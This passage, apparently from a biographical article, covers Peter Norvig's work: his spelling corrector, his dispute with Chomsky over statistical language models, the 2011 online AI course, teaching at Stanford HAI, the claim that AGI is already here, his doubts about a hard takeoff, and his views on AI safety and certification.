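P(w) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and choose the c that maximises:

P(c) × P(w | c)

P(c) is how often the word c appears in English, which the program can estimate by counting. P(w | c) is how often someone who means c types w. Norvig's example is "thew", which could be a slip for "the" or "thaw". Changing one vowel seems a likelier mistake than adding a "w", which favours "thaw", but "the" is a much commoner word. In the table, the frequency of "the" is close to Norvig's count and the other figures are invented:

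| Candidate c | P(c) | P("thew" given c) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.07 | 0.000002 | 0.00000014 |
| thaw | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |

A writer who means "thaw" is 500 times as likely to type "thew" as one who means "the", but "the" is 70,000 times as common a word as "thaw". The probability of the typo multiplied by the frequency of the word is therefore 140 times as large for "the", so the program should choose "the".

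The real program counted the words in a file of about 1.1 million words, 7 per cent of which were "the". Norvig had no data on spelling mistakes during the flight, so he replaced P(w | c) with a crude rule. If any known words are one edit away, the program chooses the most common of them; otherwise it chooses the most common known word two edits away. An edit deletes, inserts or replaces one letter, or swaps two neighbouring letters. A word of n letters has 54n + 25 possible single edits, or 241 for "thew", but few of them produce real words.

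Norvig aimed for 80 to 90 per cent accuracy. The program corrected 75 per cent of the 270 misspellings he used during development and 68 per cent of 400 he had kept aside. Unlike his doctoral program FAUSTUS, this one had a score on examples he had not prepared for. About a tenth of the words in the second set were missing from his word list, so the program could not find them. The crude rule caused other mistakes, such as turning "adres" into "acres", one edit away, instead of "address", two edits away. No program can determine whether "thear" means "their" or "there" without looking at the neighbouring words. Norvig's remedy for nearly all of these failures was more data.

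### The dispute with Chomsky

The linguist Noam Chomsky criticized this approach at a 2011 symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When the psychologist Steven Pinker asked about the success of probabilistic models of language, Chomsky replied that there had been some successes but many failures, and that the field had adopted a novel notion of success, "approximating unanalyzed data". Norvig responded with a long essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, which breaks Chomsky's position into five objections. These are Norvig's paraphrases, and they are blunter than what Chomsky said at the symposium.

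The most basic objection was that engineering success is irrelevant to science. Norvig agreed that such success is not the goal of science, but thought it was evidence that a model had got something right. He had switched to statistical models after about 14 years of trying to make logical rules work, and saw nobody switching the other way. According to *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, every major search engine and speech recogniser was by then "trained and probabilistic". This is hard to reconcile with Google's handwritten ranking formula of three years earlier, unless Google had replaced the formula or Norvig was counting other parts of the search engine.

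Chomsky had also compared gathering facts about language to collecting butterflies, and said research should aim to find explanatory principles. Norvig answered that science needs both and has always spent most of its effort on facts. He looked through the latest issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel prizes, and judged that all of them were more about accurate description than insight. This is weak evidence, as he half admitted, because he was the only judge and had a stake in the answer.

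A third complaint was that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters. Norvig accepted that nobody can understand one by reading its parameters one by one, but argued that people can learn from where it succeeds and fails. He also argued that a probabilistic model can provide insight, just as the ideal gas law explains how gases behave without tracking the path of every molecule. He thought the real disagreement was the one the statistician Leo Breiman had described in 2001, between researchers who want a simple model of how nature produces the data and those who will accept any function that predicts well.

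Chomsky's technical argument was that people start from a meaning and build a sentence with a tree-like structure, rather than choosing each word by its probability given the previous two. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles around", the verb must agree with "she" however many times the speaker repeats "ever", and a model that uses only the last few words will miss this connection when "she" is too far back. Norvig agreed, but pointed out that this rules out only one kind of probabilistic model. He added that Chomsky had studied how people produce sentences, whereas listeners plainly deal with probabilities because they have to guess what a speaker meant from noisy and ambiguous sounds.

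Norvig tested one of Chomsky's arguments against statistical models of language. In 1957 Chomsky had observed that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although no English speaker had met either before. He later argued that any new sentence must have a probability of zero, so probability could not distinguish the two. But a model can assign some probability to word sequences it has not seen. The simplest way is to add one to every count. If a word appears 1,000 times in the data and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, a pair that starts with that word and never occurs gets a probability of 1/51,000 instead of zero. Norvig trained a crude model of this kind on books published from 1800 to 1954, and it made Chomsky's sentence about 10,000 times as probable as the reversed one. Pereira had already got a ratio of 200,000 with a better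 model. Norvig's result refutes the claim that such models cannot distinguish the two sentences, though probability is still not the same as grammaticality.

The last objection was that statistical models cannot learn language at all, so much of it must be innate. It drew on a 1967 theorem by E. M. Gold, who proved that for some families of formal languages no learner can always identify the right one from example sentences alone. Norvig replied that children face a different task, and that in 1969 J. J. Horning had shown that a learner can identify probabilistic grammars to within a small error. Norvig originally thought it "much more likely" that children use something like statistical inference. In the current version of the essay, he says only that the innate ability could use such inference, and that nobody knows whether that ability is specific to language.

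Large language models have since settled part of the argument. They are statistical models that learn to predict the next piece of text, and they write pages of grammatical prose in which verbs agree with distant subjects, so claims that such models could not do this are no longer tenable. The models also surprised Norvig's side. In 2011 he thought that adding grammatical trees to a model of word sequences might improve its judgements, but today's developers do not supply trees, and the models learn the structure from text.

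The success of language models is much weaker evidence about people. A model picks each word using probabilities based on the words before it. Chomsky denied that speakers do something close to this, and a model's good output cannot show that he was wrong. Models do show that a learner with no built-in grammar can acquire one from enough data, but they train on vastly more words than any child hears, so they don't show that the amount a child hears would be enough.

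Chomsky's complaint about understanding has also survived. Even Russell was still waiting in October 2026 to understand deep learning fully before revising the textbook.

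## Online teaching, Stanford and public views on AI, 2010–2026

In 2010, while directing research at Google, Norvig taught Stanford's introductory AI class with Sebastian Thrun, a roboticist who led Google's driverless car project. Stanford asked them to teach it again in 2011. They decided to open it to people around the world who could not attend the university, as Norvig told HAI in an October 2021 interview. The free online version ran from October to December 2011.

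### How the online course worked

Norvig explained the design in a 2012 TED talk. He and Thrun wanted each student to feel they had a private tutor, so they made short videos instead of filming their lectures. A typical video lasted two minutes, and none ran longer than six. Each was followed by a question that the student had to answer before going on. Few questions involved putting numbers into a formula, because Norvig wanted students to work out the main ideas for themselves.

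Students could watch the videos at any time during the week, but homework was due by the end of it. Norvig thought that without a deadline, people might never get round to the work. The deadline also kept everyone on the same material, so a student who was stuck could often get an answer from another student on a forum within minutes.

Accounts of the course's size differ. Norvig told HAI that 100,000 people signed up and 16,000 completed it, while HAI's biography of him says 160,000 signed up. In the TED talk he also said 160,000 signed up, and that more than 20,000 finished all the homework.

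| Signed up | Finished | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 16,000 | 16% |
| 160,000 | 16,000 | 10% |
| 160,000 | 20,000 | 12.5% |

The larger enrolment figure is probably more accurate, since Norvig gave it within months of the course and gave the smaller one a decade later. On any of these counts, at least five in six people who signed up did not finish, though signing up was free and many presumably never meant to do the work. Even the lowest count of finishers is about 80 times the size of the 2010 class, which had about 200 students.

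Norvig himself criticized the course's reach, telling HAI that it had still reached only "a select group of highly self-motivated learners". He said the harder task was to reach people who doubted that they could learn new things and thought technology was for others. Besides good material, they would need a sense of community, with support from mentors and other students.

Thrun later co-founded Udacity, an online course company, where Norvig taught a programming course. HAI's biography credits the AI class with "helping to kick off" the wave of massive open online courses (MOOCs). "Helping" is fair, because educators had been running smaller MOOCs since 2008 and Stanford offered two other free courses that same autumn. Andrew Ng, who taught the one on machine learning, then co-founded Coursera, Udacity's main rival.

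### Teaching at HAI

Norvig joined HAI as a Distinguished Education Fellow in autumn 2021. He said that after 20 years with one company and 18 months stuck working from home, it was a good time to try something new and concentrate on education. His task was to develop tools and materials that explain the main ideas of AI. In a seminar the following year, which HAI announced as *Education for AI and by AI*, he discussed what learners now need to know about AI and how AI could help people learn other subjects.

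Norvig thought that AI classes prepared students badly for real projects. A teacher typically hands out a clear problem, a dataset and an objective, and the student builds a model that scores well. At work, people have to choose the objective and find the data themselves. Northeastern University's *Peter Norvig Redefines AI Success with Call For Human-Centered Solutions* (2023) reports that he admitted the first edition of his textbook had the same fault, because it assumed that a professor or boss would say what to maximise.

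His example in that talk was COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk and then not reoffend. Norvig said the developers had concentrated on accuracy and overlooked the harm of such false alarms. Invented figures show how accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose there are 100 defendants in each of two groups, and half of each group reoffend:

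| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rated high-risk | 20 | 10 |
| Wrongly rated low-risk | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| False alarms among the 50 who do not reoffend | 40% | 20% |

Anyone who checks only accuracy will conclude that the software treats the groups alike. To avoid this, Norvig proposed involving people from several disciplines at the start and combining four or five measures when no single one captures the goal. He also wanted developers to look beyond their users. For example, the designers of a driverless car should consider pedestrians, other drivers, unemployment and urban sprawl as well as passengers. That makes the objective fairer but harder to write down, because somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

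In *AGI Is Here*, a November 2025 Info-Tech Research Group podcast interview with Geoff Nielson, Norvig said he was teaching a class at HAI. The institute had also recently run a boot camp for congressional aides that covered the current state of AI, its promises and threats, and what Congress might do about them. Norvig described this work as education rather than advocacy.

In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with the Stanford Data Science initiative. The combined institute kept the HAI name, and the computer scientist James Landay led it. Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of HAI, became a special adviser on AI to the university.

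It is less clear whether Norvig still works at Google. His remark about trying something new after 20 years suggests that he left in 2021, and Noema, a magazine he has written for, lists only his Stanford post. But Northeastern called him a Google researcher in 2023, and so did Info-Tech in 2025. His résumé, the most recent evidence, still listed his Google job as current in August 2026 and gave a Google email address. HAI's biography also lists him at Google, but it is weak evidence because it describes a book from 2022 as forthcoming. He most likely still has a position at Google but no longer runs research there.

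### "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here"

In October 2023 Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the language models of the day had already achieved the most important parts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks.

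Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their argument on a comparison with ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but unlike earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer, it could follow sequences of instructions with loops and conditions, which made it suitable for any kind of calculation. People now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer, despite its faults. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way.

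Older AI systems did only what their engineers had planned. Deep Blue played chess, and MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, dealt with bacterial infections. Language models cover almost any topic and many kinds of tasks. They work in dozens of languages, and some handle images and sound as well as text.

The essay puts most weight on a fifth kind of generality, the ability to learn a new task from the prompt. A user might define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take", and ask for more. The model can attempt this even if no engineer thought of the task. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task someone can describe.

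The comparison with ENIAC is weaker than it looks. A computer is general in an exact sense, since it can run any program given enough time and memory. Nobody has proved anything similar about the tasks a trained language model can do. The essay points out that neural networks, stacked in the right way, can perform the same calculations as any program, but that shows only that such networks are possible, not what a particular network has learned.

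The following week, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom the essay had named as a critic, replied with the computer scientist Ernest Davis in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). They accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of lowering the standard for AGI, since earlier definitions had required a system to be reliable as well as general. They pointed out that the models of 2023 made up facts, broke the rules of chess and failed at five-digit multiplication.

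Marcus and Davis also denied that generality amounts to intelligence. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games and later found they were good for training neural networks, but nobody thinks that makes a graphics chip intelligent. This part of their reply is incomplete, because people have to write new software for each new use of a chip, whereas a language model can take on a new task from a description in ordinary English.

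The complaint about reliability is stronger. Models have since overcome many of the failures on the list, but that does not show that the 2023 models were AGI. Measuring generality and ability separately would resolve much of the dispute. According to *AGI Defined*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Google researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a scale that does this and rated the large models of the time "emerging AGI". More academics have since reached Norvig's conclusion. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a comment in *Nature* in which four San Diego scholars argue that AGI has arrived.

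By 2025 Norvig saw little use in the term "AGI". He told Info-Tech Research Group that everyone defines it differently and that he would rather work on making the systems more reliable and safer. But he still thought that anyone given a current chatbot in 1990 would have called it AGI. He thought people resisted the label because the technology had reached them gradually.

### Gradual progress or a hard takeoff

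Norvig expects AI to keep advancing in small steps. He said people would have called it a singularity if they had gone from driving to the library to carrying the world's information in their pockets in a single day. Because the change took years, they got used to it.

He therefore doubts that there will be a hard takeoff, in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind within days or weeks. In the version he described to Nielson, one team's model doubles in ability in a week, then in a day, then in an hour. His main evidence against it was that the leading groups had stayed roughly level.

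The 2023 essay gives another reason to doubt sudden jumps. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly once models reach a certain size, but this can be an effect of how researchers score them. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right. If that chance rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers makes steady improvement look sudden. This is a good answer to the fear that abilities will emerge suddenly, but it does not rule out a hard takeoff, which depends on AI speeding up its own development.

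The best measurements of the pace come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (METR, November 2026) reports models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

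growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10 times

At that rate, three doublings take almost 11 months, compared with eight days and an hour in the scenario Norvig rejects. A hard takeoff also requires one developer to pull far ahead of the rest, and the leading developers are still close together. So even very fast progress is not yet the hard takeoff he said would not happen.

The trend does not entirely support Norvig's view, however. In early 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, so progress has since sped up, and a hard takeoff would begin with doubling times getting shorter. METR's tasks are also largely software work of the kind AI research needs, so better models could help shorten the next doubling. Norvig's comparison with smartphones gives no reason to think progress will stop accelerating while its speed is still manageable.

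Norvig worries about how quickly AI could change jobs. Most Americans once farmed and now only a few per cent do, but that change took generations, and families could adapt as children chose other work. Someone who loses one job after another within a few years has no such chance. Norvig compared a full-time job to an insurance policy because it gives people a steady income. If AI makes jobs less steady, he thinks people will need some other protection, perhaps a universal basic income, but he is not sure what form that protection should take.

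### Misuse, open models and certification

Norvig agreed in the interview that he was gently optimistic. He expected "bad things" to happen but thought the good would outweigh them. His greatest concern was that AI would give small groups more power to do harm. He said that imposing your will on others took an aircraft carrier group fifty years ago, but that a set of cheap drones can now be as effective. He took some comfort from research by Anthropic and others suggesting that the key facts for making a deadly pathogen were not publicly available, but he could imagine a future model working out promising ideas from general biochemistry.

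Norvig worried less about misinformation than many people do. He argued that cheap labour already produces plenty of junk, and that the hard part is building networks to spread it. He was also concerned about inequality, which he saw as a problem with digital technology in general. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a few companies can serve everyone and collect most of the profits.

Norvig used to be hesitant about open models, which anyone can download and run, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can at least keep a record of dangerous requests. By 2025 he had come to agree with his former Google colleague Eric Schmidt that it was too late to keep such models from bad actors, who could make or get them. "There's nothing you can do about that now," he said, and he thought everyone else might as well have the benefits.

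That reasoning works for models that are already public, since nobody can recall them, but it is less convincing for future ones. A government may be able to build a powerful model itself, but most of the small groups Norvig worries about would need someone else to release one. He proposed strengthening defences. Attackers succeed because software has many vulnerabilities, and an AI system could search a million lines of code for them and suggest repairs.

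Norvig did not want to leave AI safety mainly to governments, which he thought were too slow, and he believed existing law already covered most harms; murder, for example, is a crime whatever the weapon. He said the big companies took their internal AI policies seriously, though as a long-time Google employee he is not a neutral judge. He also suggested that engineers who work on the most powerful models might need a professional certificate, as civil engineers do before they can build a bridge.

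The last part of his plan was testing by outside organisations, and he has joined an AI safety board at Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products. When electricity was new, he said, people were afraid it would kill them. Underwriters Laboratories put a label on appliances it had found safe. Consumers trusted the label, so manufacturers volunteered their products for testing. Norvig thought a non-profit of this kind could adapt faster than a regulator.

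An AI model is much harder to certify than a toaster. Testers know what a toaster is for and can list the ways it might hurt someone. Norvig calls language models general because they can do things their designers never imagined, and no tester can check for all of those. Toaster buyers also have a reason to look for a safety label, since a faulty toaster endangers them. That incentive is weaker for AI models, because the victims of misuse are usually other people and an attacker will not care whether a model is certified.
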